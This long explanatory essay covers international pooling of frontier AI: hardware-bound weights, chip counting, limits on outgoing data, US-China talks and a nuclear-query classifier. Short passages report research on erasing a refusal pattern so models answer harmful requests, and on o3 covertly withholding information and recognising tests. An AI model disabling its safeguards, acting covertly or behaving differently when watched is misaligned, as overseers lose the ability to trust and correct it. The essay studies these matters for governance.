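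Another approach would build the model into hardware. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed that governments halt production of chips that can train frontier models and allow only "inference-only" chips, which run existing models. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two members of the group, explain the plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The plan is meant to pause training for perhaps ten years, but some of the hardware would also suit a shared model. Makers could restrict the chips to approved models. They could even build one model's weights permanently into a chip, as group members note in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*.

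If A and B supplied C with such chips, C's agency could not change the weights inside them to fine-tune the model on its intercepts. Each chip would contain one copy of the model, so inspectors could also count copies by counting chips. But the agency could still include intercepts in its requests, and an expert laboratory might be able to read the weights out of the circuits. Model-specific chips already exist, but they sell poorly for frontier use because developers replace their models so often. A long pause in training would reduce that problem.

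### Detecting a copy

Inspectors can look for missing plutonium, but nothing goes missing when a model is copied. The common body could make the weights in each member's copy slightly different, which might identify the source if a copy appeared on the internet. But C's agency would have no reason to let its copy become public, so inspectors would have to look for the equipment that runs the copy, the work it does or the data leaving the common centre.

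Counting **chips** is the most developed of these methods. *Summary* (2026), by MIRI, a US research institute that works on AI risk, proposes that international inspectors visit data centres to count chips and check them for tampering, much as inspectors visited missile sites under the START nuclear treaties. Location tracking could help between visits, and committees in both houses of the US Congress have backed requiring it on exported advanced chips. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* traces this requirement to the proposed Chip Security Act.

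Counting chips is much more likely to expose a secret training run than a secret copy of a model. The researchers who proposed the pause estimate that training a model well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Running a stolen model takes very few. Kimi K3's file is 1.56 terabytes, and some current AI chips have 192 gigabytes of memory each, so nine could hold it. Two ordinary eight-chip servers might serve a small team of analysts. An agency processing millions of intercepts a day would need many more servers, but it could put them in a military data centre that already ran other models.

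Checks on **workloads** would try to establish what the chips are doing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, argues that states could verify rules on AI development and use in data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. In one scheme it describes, states would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a separate centre that all parties had checked and trusted. This centre could analyse evidence about the workloads without revealing the underlying data to the other side.

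The scheme would suit a common centre that serves hospitals, since all three states could inspect it from the start. It would be harder to apply to C's closed centre. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII*, part of a draft treaty on halting dangerous AI development, would vary inspections by how sensitive a site is and keep military secrets on the chips hidden from inspectors. An inspector might then confirm that a closed centre was not training a large model. To show that the centre was not running the shared model, the inspector would need a way to recognise that model's weights among the agency's other work, even after the agency had altered them. The Oxford report also expresses more doubt about checking AI in mobile devices such as weapons, and predicts severe political obstacles there.

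Limits on **outgoing data** act earlier, while the weights are still in the common centre. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it restricts how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Such limits work because answers are tiny compared with a model. If 10,000 people use the common centre at once and each receives 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes a token, the answers total two megabytes a second. At that rate, a 1.56-terabyte file would take nine days to leave, and nobody would get any answers during that time. A thief who hid the file in one per cent of the traffic would need about two and a half years, and the model would be old by then.

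These limits on outgoing data fail if someone carries a disk out of the building or opens a second connection. They also can't stop distillation, which needs only the model's ordinary answers. Companies use the limits against hackers and dishonest employees, who don't own the building. A state hosting the shared model could control the building, so a version for states would need guards from several countries at the doors and inspectors who could examine every cable.

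Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both countries. They set out their proposal in Just Security's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026). They favour constraints that the parties can verify and report on and that independent auditors can check. A limit on large training runs fits this description better than a rule barring C's intelligence agency from using the shared model, because that rule would give auditors much less to examine.

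Researchers disagree about how soon such audits could work. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the US company Gladstone AI, told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to verify confidently that China had stopped does not exist today. The Oxford report's estimate of a "few years" is compatible with that, but it assumes that governments pay for the work. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents verification as a way for the two countries to pursue shared safety commitments with more confidence in each other. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a draft scheme by the researcher Cankaya that would let adversaries check what is happening inside a data centre. They would have to test the scheme before relying on it.

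### Whether weights can be legally secret

Custody also raises a legal problem if a model contains information on how to build a nuclear weapon. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is "restricted data" from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out from public sources. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the rule could apply to a model's answers and perhaps to its weights.

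Zhang and Henderson rely mainly on a case from 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist, had interviewed scientists and officials and worked out from public information how a hydrogen bomb functions. When *The Progressive* magazine planned to print his article, the government sued. It accepted that the separate facts were public but argued that the danger lay in bringing certain concepts together for the first time. The judge temporarily blocked publication. Zhang and Henderson think a court could treat a language model's output the same way, because a model also combines scattered public facts.

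Zhang and Henderson distinguish between open and closed models. If a developer publishes weights from which people can extract nuclear secrets, the weights, or the part that holds the secrets, might be restricted data. If the provider keeps the weights and filters the answers, perhaps only an answer that reveals those secrets would be restricted data. To punish someone for communicating restricted data, the government must show that they intended to injure the United States or had reason to believe the data would be used to do so. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a company's own published warnings about nuclear risk could help prove that it had reason to believe this.

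The argument is untested for AI, and even the 1979 case offers limited support. The government dropped the case later that year after other publications had printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the restriction was constitutional. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the constitutional right to free speech probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still class limits on releasing open models as prior restraint, the kind of advance ban on publication that American courts are most reluctant to allow.

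If the argument succeeded, it would directly affect Intelsat for AGI. The United States can share restricted data with allies only under special agreements, such as the one it has had with Britain since 1958. It might need agreements with seven more founders before it could give them usable copies of the weights. A court would also have to decide whether handing over an encrypted file and one-sixth of the shares needed to open it counts as communicating a secret.

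The law would be a reason to keep the weights in one filtered centre, which A and B might want for other reasons. If that centre were in the United States, the secrecy claim would also give the American government grounds to keep foreign staff and inspectors away from the weights. The founders could reduce this risk, with little loss to the hospitals, by filtering nuclear weapons design out of the training data.

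## Pooling safety research and testing while development stays national

States A, B and C could avoid most disputes over a shared model by building their own models and pooling only safety research and testing. They would still have to decide how much to show each other, because safety researchers study the same models that developers and armed forces use, and sometimes need access to the same secrets. Some safety research also makes models more useful, including for military purposes.

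### What each kind of safety work would reveal

Evaluations measure what a model can do and how it behaves. States can share the software that runs the tests while revealing very little. The UK's AISI, for example, publicly releases its testing software, Inspect. Test questions are more sensitive when the subject is secret, because a realistic test of warhead design has to cover the steps that designers find hard. Results can be sensitive too. If A told C that A's own model had failed to attack a certain kind of power grid, C would learn about the model's limits and which targets A's testers had in mind.

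Testers also need ways to draw out a model's best performance, known as elicitation. A rival can use the same methods to get better performance from its own models. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This helps in evaluations, but it also improves performance on many tasks, and developers now build the technique into some reasoning models.

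Alignment training changes how a model tends to behave, for example by making it more likely to follow instructions, answer honestly and accept correction. Researchers can publish a general method without releasing the model they tried it on. But C's agency can then use the method too, and a model that reliably does what its operators intend is both safer and better at signals intelligence. Joint experiments on the best models are harder to arrange because they require weights and training data that developers keep private.

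Interpretability researchers look for the internal signals behind a model's behaviour. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusals in 13 openly published chat models depended on a single pattern in each model's internal signals. When they erased the pattern, the models answered harmful requests. A joint team could develop such methods on open models, such as Kimi K3, and let each state apply them to its own models in private. Findings about a closed model would be riskier to share, because they might show someone who stole the model how to disable its safeguards.

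Verification tools check claims about a model or a data centre, such as how much computation a training run used. A tool's design can be public, but using it may involve letting inspectors into the data centre, where they can learn about the hardware and its weaknesses.

Incident reports are used to warn others about events such as a theft of weights or a model breaking out of a test environment. A warning has to be specific to be useful, but the details may expose an unreleased model, a victim's weak defences or how C's agency noticed the attack. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a reporting standard has to set out who receives what information, and how serious an incident must be before anyone has to report it. C would probably want an exception for accidents inside its intelligence agency, even those involving its most capable models.

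### Areas that rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues asked which areas of safety research would be least risky for rivals, such as the United States and China, to work on together. They judged each area by four risks. Joint work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, expose other secrets, or give a rival an opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

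The four areas they rated only partly match the kinds of work described above. Protocols are written procedures and standards, including those for reporting incidents. Infrastructure means shared software and computing for safety research. They did not rate alignment training or interpretability as separate areas.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opportunity for harm |
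|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that protocols and verification are easier to share than evaluations and infrastructure. They don't rank the areas further, but their ratings put protocols first and infrastructure last.

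Protocols are well suited to pooling because they mostly consist of things all sides already know. Rivals could agree on a definition of an AI incident, or on standards for protecting weights, without describing their own security systems. The main danger is political, because governments and companies have sometimes used international standards bodies to promote rules that favour their own industries.

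Parties to a verification agreement can decide in advance what a check will reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let each other fly unarmed aircraft over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. But a state that helps build a verification tool might hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

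Joint evaluations are less promising for cooperation because they involve elicitation (drawing out a model's full capabilities), and because tests of cyber or nuclear skill require specialist knowledge that a state may want to protect. Both problems are smaller in tests for false or biased answers. Shared infrastructure is a concern because a computing cluster built for safety research can also train a military model, although other members would be more likely to notice this on a shared cluster than on a national one.

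These ratings are the researchers' own judgements and cover only the risks of cooperation, so an area may be rated safe to share because the shared work contains little of value. The ratings date from April 2025, a year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That model's results suggest that details of cyber evaluations have since become more sensitive, because the models under test can do more damage.

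Rivals have made this kind of exchange before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Each country benefited if the other avoided an accidental detonation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The two countries later tested ways of measuring each other's nuclear explosions, which helped them make progress on limiting tests.

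Researchers in the United States and China work together on AI more than researchers in any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017. However, most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author, and the two governments have cooperated much less than researchers have.

### Whether safety research improves capability

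Pooled safety work would be a poor way to restrain military AI if it made everyone's models more capable. The best-known example of safety work with this effect is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which began as alignment research and became a standard part of building commercial chatbots. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. OpenAI used the method in 2022 to make GPT-3 follow instructions. People then preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

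Interpretability research can have similar effects. Researchers at Anthropic described small circuits in language models, called induction heads, that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Another group then used the same kind of task to design H3, a network architecture that it hoped would be faster than existing ones.

Richard Ren and colleagues looked for a more general pattern in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined the results of dozens of models on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each model. They then calculated how closely the results of each safety test followed that score. One common way to do this is to rank the models twice, once by capability and once by safety, and compare the ranks:

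correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1)).

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th in capability, and 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th in safety. Four of them differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4, and the correlation is 1 − 24 ÷ 120, or 0.8. If the two rankings were identical, it would be 1.

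Ren and colleagues found that scores on some widely used safety tests had correlations of roughly 0.8 with models' general capabilities. These tests included TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Scores on many tests also correlated with the amount of computation used in training. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in its models as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

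But scores on other safety tests did not improve with capability. More capable models were not reliably less biased or less inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. On WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues later used, more capable models looked less safe because they knew more. Ren and colleagues proposed defining AI safety as a set of goals that researchers can empirically separate from general progress in capability.

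A correlation also does not show that safety research makes models more capable. More capable models may score better on safety tests without anyone having worked on safety. If so, a pool would be wasting money more than giving away secrets, since its members' scores would have risen anyway. The history of training models on human feedback is stronger evidence for the objection, because that safety method itself made models more useful.

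Later experiments suggest that researchers can change some safety properties without adding much capability. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British group that tests AI for deception, reported training two OpenAI models to consider written rules against covert behaviour before acting. Across a range of tests, the o3 model took covert actions, such as withholding information it should have disclosed, in 13 per cent of cases before the training and 0.4 per cent after it. The trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which may explain part of the drop. The data filtering by O'Brien and colleagues removed knowledge of dual-use biology and left knowledge of other subjects largely unaffected.

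Neither result gives an intelligence agency a new skill, although the agency would benefit from a model that deceived its operators less. A, B and C could choose projects of this kind and, before sharing each new method, check it for side effects by comparing a model's scores on ordinary tasks before and after applying it. If they shared only methods shown to leave those scores unchanged, they would lose little, but they could not share human feedback or its successor.

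### Testing and research that governments already share

The best-known pool for safety testing began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

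The members keep their own institutes and mainly compare methods. In their first joint exercise, they tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta had already published, in areas such as general knowledge and performance in several languages. Bucknall and colleagues note that the exercise used Inspect and Project Moonshot, a similar tool from Singapore. Because the model and software were public, the members had very little to hide from one another.

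National security testing stays mostly outside the network. In the same week as the network's first meeting, the United States set up a separate national task force to test models for security risks, with members from the Pentagon and the nuclear laboratories. The summits from which the network grew have a similar limit. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covers only civil applications, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". Britain and the United States refused to sign it, and the British government complained that it did not cover national security enough.

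Some institutes cooperate more closely in pairs. The *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* announced that the two countries' institutes would work together on AI safety. Canada's institute later became a partner in the Alignment Project, a research fund that AISI launched in July 2025 with about £15 million. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic were also partners. The fund offered researchers grants of up to £1 million and access to computing. By February 2026, it had grown to about £27 million, with OpenAI and Microsoft among the new contributors.

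The Alignment Project pools money and computing but leaves the models with their developers. This makes it acceptable to competing companies and to governments that would not share a military model. It also means outside researchers often have to work on smaller or open models, and cannot be sure their methods will work on frontier models.

Developers have a joint body of their own, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It works on common safety practices, such as how to test a model for dangerous skills. In 2025 its members agreed to tell each other about threats and weaknesses in their models. The forum has no power over governments, and its members limit what they tell each other to protect commercial secrets.

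Classified information limits the forum too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* describes workshops in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, where experts said that nuclear risks are difficult to judge without access to highly classified information. The participants therefore left weapons design aside and studied how AI might help somebody steal nuclear material or sabotage a nuclear plant. The forum plans to design tests for these risks that need no classified information. But plant operators also keep many details of their security secret, and without those details developers can struggle to decide which test results should worry them.

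### The Paris call of November 2026

The most recent attempt to pool safety work more widely is the Paris call for AI safety and security, of 9 November 2026. French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants, in person and online. He listed three priorities in a post reproduced in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026): independent public assessment of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and accountability for developers.

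The governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), a Turkish report based on the Canadian government's announcement, also lists four research and advocacy organisations and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting but are not on that list. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange on assessing risks but said that states could monitor models in different ways.

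The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut down their systems when something goes badly wrong, according to the Canadian technology site BetaKit. The tests should cover malicious use and loss of control. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that non-sensitive results would go into a public directory, and that the French announcement set no timetable or penalties.

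The word "non-sensitive" allows the same split as in the safety-institute network. A developer could publish how often its model gives false medical advice and leave out how well the model attacks a power grid. That would avoid giving the public a list of useful attacks, but governments that rely on the directory would learn least about the capabilities they fear most. They would need a second, restricted channel for those results and would have to agree on who could use it.

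The governments of the United States and China have not signed the call, and neither have Google and Meta. Independent testers could therefore examine OpenAI's models under the call without learning anything comparable about Google's. BetaKit notes that it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have a separate arrangement with a narrower agenda. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the two presidents agreed at a summit in September 2026 to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to hold regular talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls these talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using the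 Trump administration's term for AI, and said the dialogue would meet by November.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described what he expected from the talks. The two countries would exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control of them, and would alert each other directly to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". This plan is close to what Bucknall and colleagues would recommend, provided the exchange covers general procedures and leaves out elicitation techniques and test results. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that Bessent did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

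Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Chinese account was more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

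This outcome is unusual because it concerns military use, which the summit statements and most civil pools leave out. It follows a November 2024 agreement in which Xi and President Biden said that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement requires a state to show its military models to the other. Each state makes a promise about its own armed forces, and the Shenzhen statement does not define a major action. For example, a fully automatic defence against incoming missiles might or might not count as one.

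The talks do not cover AI hardware. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States kept chip export controls out of its original proposal. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. The two governments can discuss how to test a model while competing over who gets the chips to train it. Leaving chips out keeps a long-running dispute from blocking the talks, but it also excludes the one part of AI that inspectors can count.

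Neither government showed interest in a common body with powers over their developers. On the day of the meeting, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has called for more international cooperation, but his proposals have focused on sharing openly published models and helping developing countries use them.

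### A nuclear safeguard built without sharing the secrets

A state and a developer can sometimes divide a piece of safety work without either handing over what it most wants to protect. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) did this with Anthropic. NNSA specialists knew which questions would help somebody build a nuclear bomb but could not tell Anthropic all their reasons. Anthropic had the model but did not want to give the government its customers' private conversations.

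They worked in stages:

1. From April 2024, NNSA specialists tested Claude for nuclear knowledge in a top-secret computing environment.
2. NNSA drew up a list of indicators that distinguish a worrying conversation from a harmless one, such as a student's questions about reactors. The list was restricted but not classified, so Anthropic's engineers could use it.
3. Anthropic wrote hundreds of artificial prompts based on the list, both harmful and harmless.
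4. It used them to develop and test a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into the two groups.
5. It began running the classifier on real conversations with Claude.

Anthropic announced the results in August 2025. In preliminary tests, the classifier sorted 96 per cent of the conversations correctly. It caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and did not wrongly flag any harmless ones. If these figures come from the same test, about 77 per cent of the prompts must have been harmful. In a set of 1,000 prompts, the classifier would miss about 40 of the 770 harmful ones and sort the other 960 correctly.

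Harmful requests are far rarer among real users than in the test, so even a small rate of false alarms would matter. Suppose a million people ask about nuclear subjects and 100 of them want to build a weapon. The classifier would catch about 95 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others, it would flag about 10,000 innocent people, and fewer than one in 100 flagged users would want to build a weapon. The test does not rule out such a rate, because a classifier with that rate would get through 100 harmless prompts without a mistake more than a third of the time.

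Anthropic saw false alarms after it deployed the classifier. Some came from people discussing nuclear weapons in connection with news about the Middle East. A second system, which summarises groups of conversations and considers them in context, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic staff who were testing Claude with harmful prompts and did not know the classifier was running.

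Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large AI companies, doubted how much NNSA's testing had established. She told *Wired* that if Claude had never learned sensitive nuclear information, its failure to reveal any would not show that the testers' questions had been thorough. Her objection applies more to the tests of Claude's knowledge than to the classifier, which has to recognise a dangerous question whether or not the model can answer it. The Frontier Model Forum's experts consider access to nuclear material a bigger obstacle to building a bomb than knowledge, so blocking questions may prevent only a small part of the risk.

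Because of the secrecy, Anthropic also cannot check the list. If NNSA omitted an indicator, perhaps because it was too revealing, Anthropic's artificial prompts would omit it too. The classifier could then score 100 per cent and still miss a whole class of dangerous questions, and only people with access to the classified information could find the gap.

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar classifiers. Governments could do the same across borders. Suppose country A has nuclear weapons and country B does not. A could give B's developers a list of indicators of dangerous questions without explaining how a weapon works. B's reactor engineers could then check whether the classifier wrongly blocked their work, but B would have to trust A that the classifier caught the right questions.

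## Whether states would keep to a split

A government loses very little by sharing a list of warning signs for a classifier. Far more is at stake with a frontier model, and a member that wants one for its armed forces has to weigh what it would lose by obeying a civil-only rule against what it would lose by breaking it.

### What each member would pay

Every member of a pool pays a share of the common model. A member that also wants a frontier model for defence can either convert the common one or run a separate national programme. Under a lax rule, which allows conversion, it pays:

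share of the pool + cost of conversion.

Under a strict civil rule, it pays:

share of the pool + cost of a separate programme.

The figures in the table are illustrative, not estimates. In the table, one generation of models costs the pool 100 billion dollars, less than the hundreds of billions that Belfield expected by 2030. A large state pays 40 per cent of this and a small state 2 per cent. Conversion costs each of them 1 billion dollars, mostly for secure data centres, staff and testing. A separate programme costs as much as the pool's, because a training run of a given size costs about the same whoever pays for it.

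| Illustrative cost, in billions of dollars | Large state | Small state |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pool, with no frontier model for defence | 40 | 2 |
| Lax rule: share + conversion | 41 | 3 |
| Strict rule: share + separate programme | 140 | 102 |
| No pool: one national model, converted for defence | 101 | 101 |

Under the strict rule, the large state pays towards two models, and it would spend 39 billion dollars less if it left the pool and trained one model for everything. Under the lax rule, it gets its defence model for 41 billion, but the pool becomes a military supplier, because the other members have put 60 billion into a model that the large state's armed forces use. The other members could charge a fee for conversion, and the large state would still save money by joining if the fee was below 60 billion, but a fee would not satisfy a member that objects to military work on principle.

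The cost of a strict rule shown in the table is too high for a state whose companies already build frontier models. The Pentagon's two-year agreement with Anthropic was worth at most 200 million dollars, because investors and other customers pay for most of the development. If American companies stayed outside the pool, the United States could obey a strict rule and buy its defence model from them, but it would then have little need for the pool. It could not buy a model this way under a plan like MAGIC, which would end frontier training by companies.

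The small state can't seriously consider spending 102 billion. For comparison, the Canadian government has committed 2 billion Canadian dollars to computing, while Meta has committed 13 billion to one data centre in Alberta. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026) describes a trade-off between control and cost. A foreign government would find it harder to restrict computing power that Canada owns, but Canada would have less of it, and probably at a higher price, than if it rented from American companies.

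A member can also break the strict rule in secret. By the earlier test for State C, it would lose by doing so if *p* × *L* > *G*. If the large state secretly converts the common model, it pays 41 billion instead of 140 billion, so its gain from cheating (*G*) is 99 billion. If the others then exclude it, it has to train the next model alone, so its loss (*L*) is the extra 60 billion. Cheating would therefore be cheaper than obeying even if discovery were certain (*p* = 1).

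The small state would never have built a separate model, so its gain, *G*, is the value of a defence version minus the cost of conversion. If the version is worth 5 billion and conversion costs 1 billion, *G* is 4 billion. If the next common model would add 10 billion to the state's economy and its share of the cost would be 2 billion, *L* is 8 billion, and a chance of discovery above one in two is enough to deter it.

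Exclusion is also a more believable threat against the small state. The other members would have to find 2 billion dollars for the next model if they excluded the small state, compared with 40 billion if they excluded the large one.

### How long a copied model keeps its value

Governments have not published how long it takes to convert a frontier model to military use, but several cases give an indication. Fine-tuning can take less than a day, as it did in each of O'Brien and colleagues' attempts to restore a small model's knowledge. Mythos Preview could attack computer networks without further training. Installing a model on a secure network takes longer. With OpenAI's help, Los Alamos had o3 running on Venado about four months after the model's release, and President Trump gave some agencies up to six months to replace Claude.

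A reasonable guess is that a prepared intelligence agency could use a copied model for translation or hacking within weeks, but would need four to six months to install and test it on a new classified network. Using the model for targeting would take longer, because the armed forces would have to connect it to sensors and test the whole system.

A state that leaves without the weights can start from an openly published model. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The gap depends on the test, though, as Kimi K3's uneven results against Fable 5 showed.

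Suppose two members, C and D, leave the pool on 1 January. C takes the newest weights, while D leaves without them and downloads an open model that is seven months behind. Both take four months to install and test their models for military use. On 1 May, C's model is four months behind the pool's latest work and D's is 11 months behind. On 1 August, if the gap between open models and the pool stays at seven months, D can download an open model as good as the one C took. Unless C can train a successor, taking the weights gives it a lead over D of about seven months.

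A copy of a model therefore loses value much faster than a stock of plutonium, which stays usable in weapons for decades. Belfield thought in 2024 that the largest training runs could grow 10,000-fold between GPT-4's release in 2023 and 2030, or nearly fourfold a year. At that rate, if C copied the pool's newest model in January, the pool's newest model a year later would come from a training run nearly four times as large, and C would feel its exclusion more with each new model.

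D would need much longer to train a frontier model. Leicht (2026) writes in *The Moonshot* that middle powers (countries with some weight in AI but far less than the United States or China) have tried for years without getting close to the frontier. Public programmes can also be slow to start. Canada had still not chosen an organisation to lead its 890-million-dollar public AI supercomputer project by the end of October 2026, according to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*. Catching up this way would probably take a small state years, if it succeeded at all, while a large state with its own frontier companies might need only months.

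Theft would be faster. When Belfield wrote, no AI company met the third of the five security levels defined by RAND, a US research institute. A company at that level can probably stop criminal groups and dishonest employees, but not the most capable states.

The seven-month figure reflects conditions in which several companies compete and some publish their weights. If developers kept their best models private for longer, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, followers might fall further behind. Under MAGIC, no competitor could lawfully follow, so a member that left with the weights could keep its lead for years. A seven-month lead could also matter much more if models began to do most AI research, because C could use the copied model to build its successor.

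### The argument over exempting defence

Supporters of a split point out that governments have often kept military work out of shared rules. France would not have joined Euratom if the treaty had stopped its bomb programme, and both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention leave out defence. A pool without a military exemption might attract only states with small armies, whose military use of AI worries other countries least.

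Supporters can also argue that a split would save money. If A, B and C each ran a 100-billion-dollar programme, they would spend 300 billion in total. If they pooled civil development and C alone built a second model for defence, they would spend 200 billion. With equal shares of the pool, A and B would each pay 33 billion, but C would pay 133 billion, more than it would spend alone. A and B could instead cover C's share. They would then pay 50 billion each, half of what they would spend alone, and C would pay 100 billion, the same as it would alone.

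This arrangement might also build trust. Engineers from the three states would work in the same centre, and their governments would get used to handling accidents and security breaches together. C's defence ministry could learn which inspections it can tolerate before anyone asks it to accept more.

Critics answer that C's national programme could become the frontier. In the example, it is as large as the pool's, and C's engineers can study everything the pool does and add their own secret work. They therefore draw on 200 billion dollars of development, while the pool's engineers draw on 100 billion. C might also move its best staff and newest chips to the closed programme. The pool would then be testing and governing models that are no longer the most capable.

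An outside rival has a further problem because it cannot see how much passes between C's civil centre and its closed one. It can see that the two have similar chips and that some engineers have worked in both, so a cautious rival would plan as though both served C's armed forces. Something similar happened with biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention, which bans them but allows protective and peaceful research, and then ran much of a huge weapons programme through Biopreparat, nominally a civil organisation that made drugs and vaccines. Western governments began to grasp the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

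Supporters can reply that national programmes already exist and that rivals already fear them. If C would run a closed programme anyway, a pool at least opens part of C's work to others. This reply is good if C's programme would be the same size with or without the pool, but weaker if joining frees C's engineers for military work, as imported uranium could free India's own supply for weapons. C could also use an exemption for projects that have little to do with defence, moving a training run to a military site to avoid an unwelcome safety rule.

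Much depends on whether the exemption covers training or only use. An exemption for use would let C's agency run the common model in private and adapt it. An exemption that included training would also let C build a larger model in secret, which is the only way its national programme could become the frontier. The draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI comes close to making this distinction, since it limits members' own training but not their use of the common model for defence.

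An exemption that covers only use addresses the worry about the frontier fairly well, and inspectors could help enforce it by counting chips. It does not satisfy members who refuse to pay for military AI, because C's agency would still be using their model. C would also have to let inspectors count the chips in its closed centre, and its defence ministry might refuse.

### What states have agreed to pool so far

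Middle powers have a financial reason to pool development. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* counts 73 cutting-edge models from the United States and China in 2024 and 13 from the rest of the world. It proposes that the EU, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and others share the cost of frontier development, since each probably can't afford to catch up alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also says that no middle power can match the United States and China alone.

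They also have a political reason, because the shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that a decision in Washington could cut off foreign users without warning. Leicht argues that if frontier models matter enough and the United States is unreliable enough, a reasonable country would conclude that it needs its own, though he still prefers deals that tie American AI to the rest of the world. This reasoning applies to armed forces as much as to hospitals. The European Council on Foreign Relations considers homegrown models better suited to sensitive government work, much of which a strict civil rule could exclude.

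None of the main agreements announced by late November 2026 commits its members to training a frontier model together.

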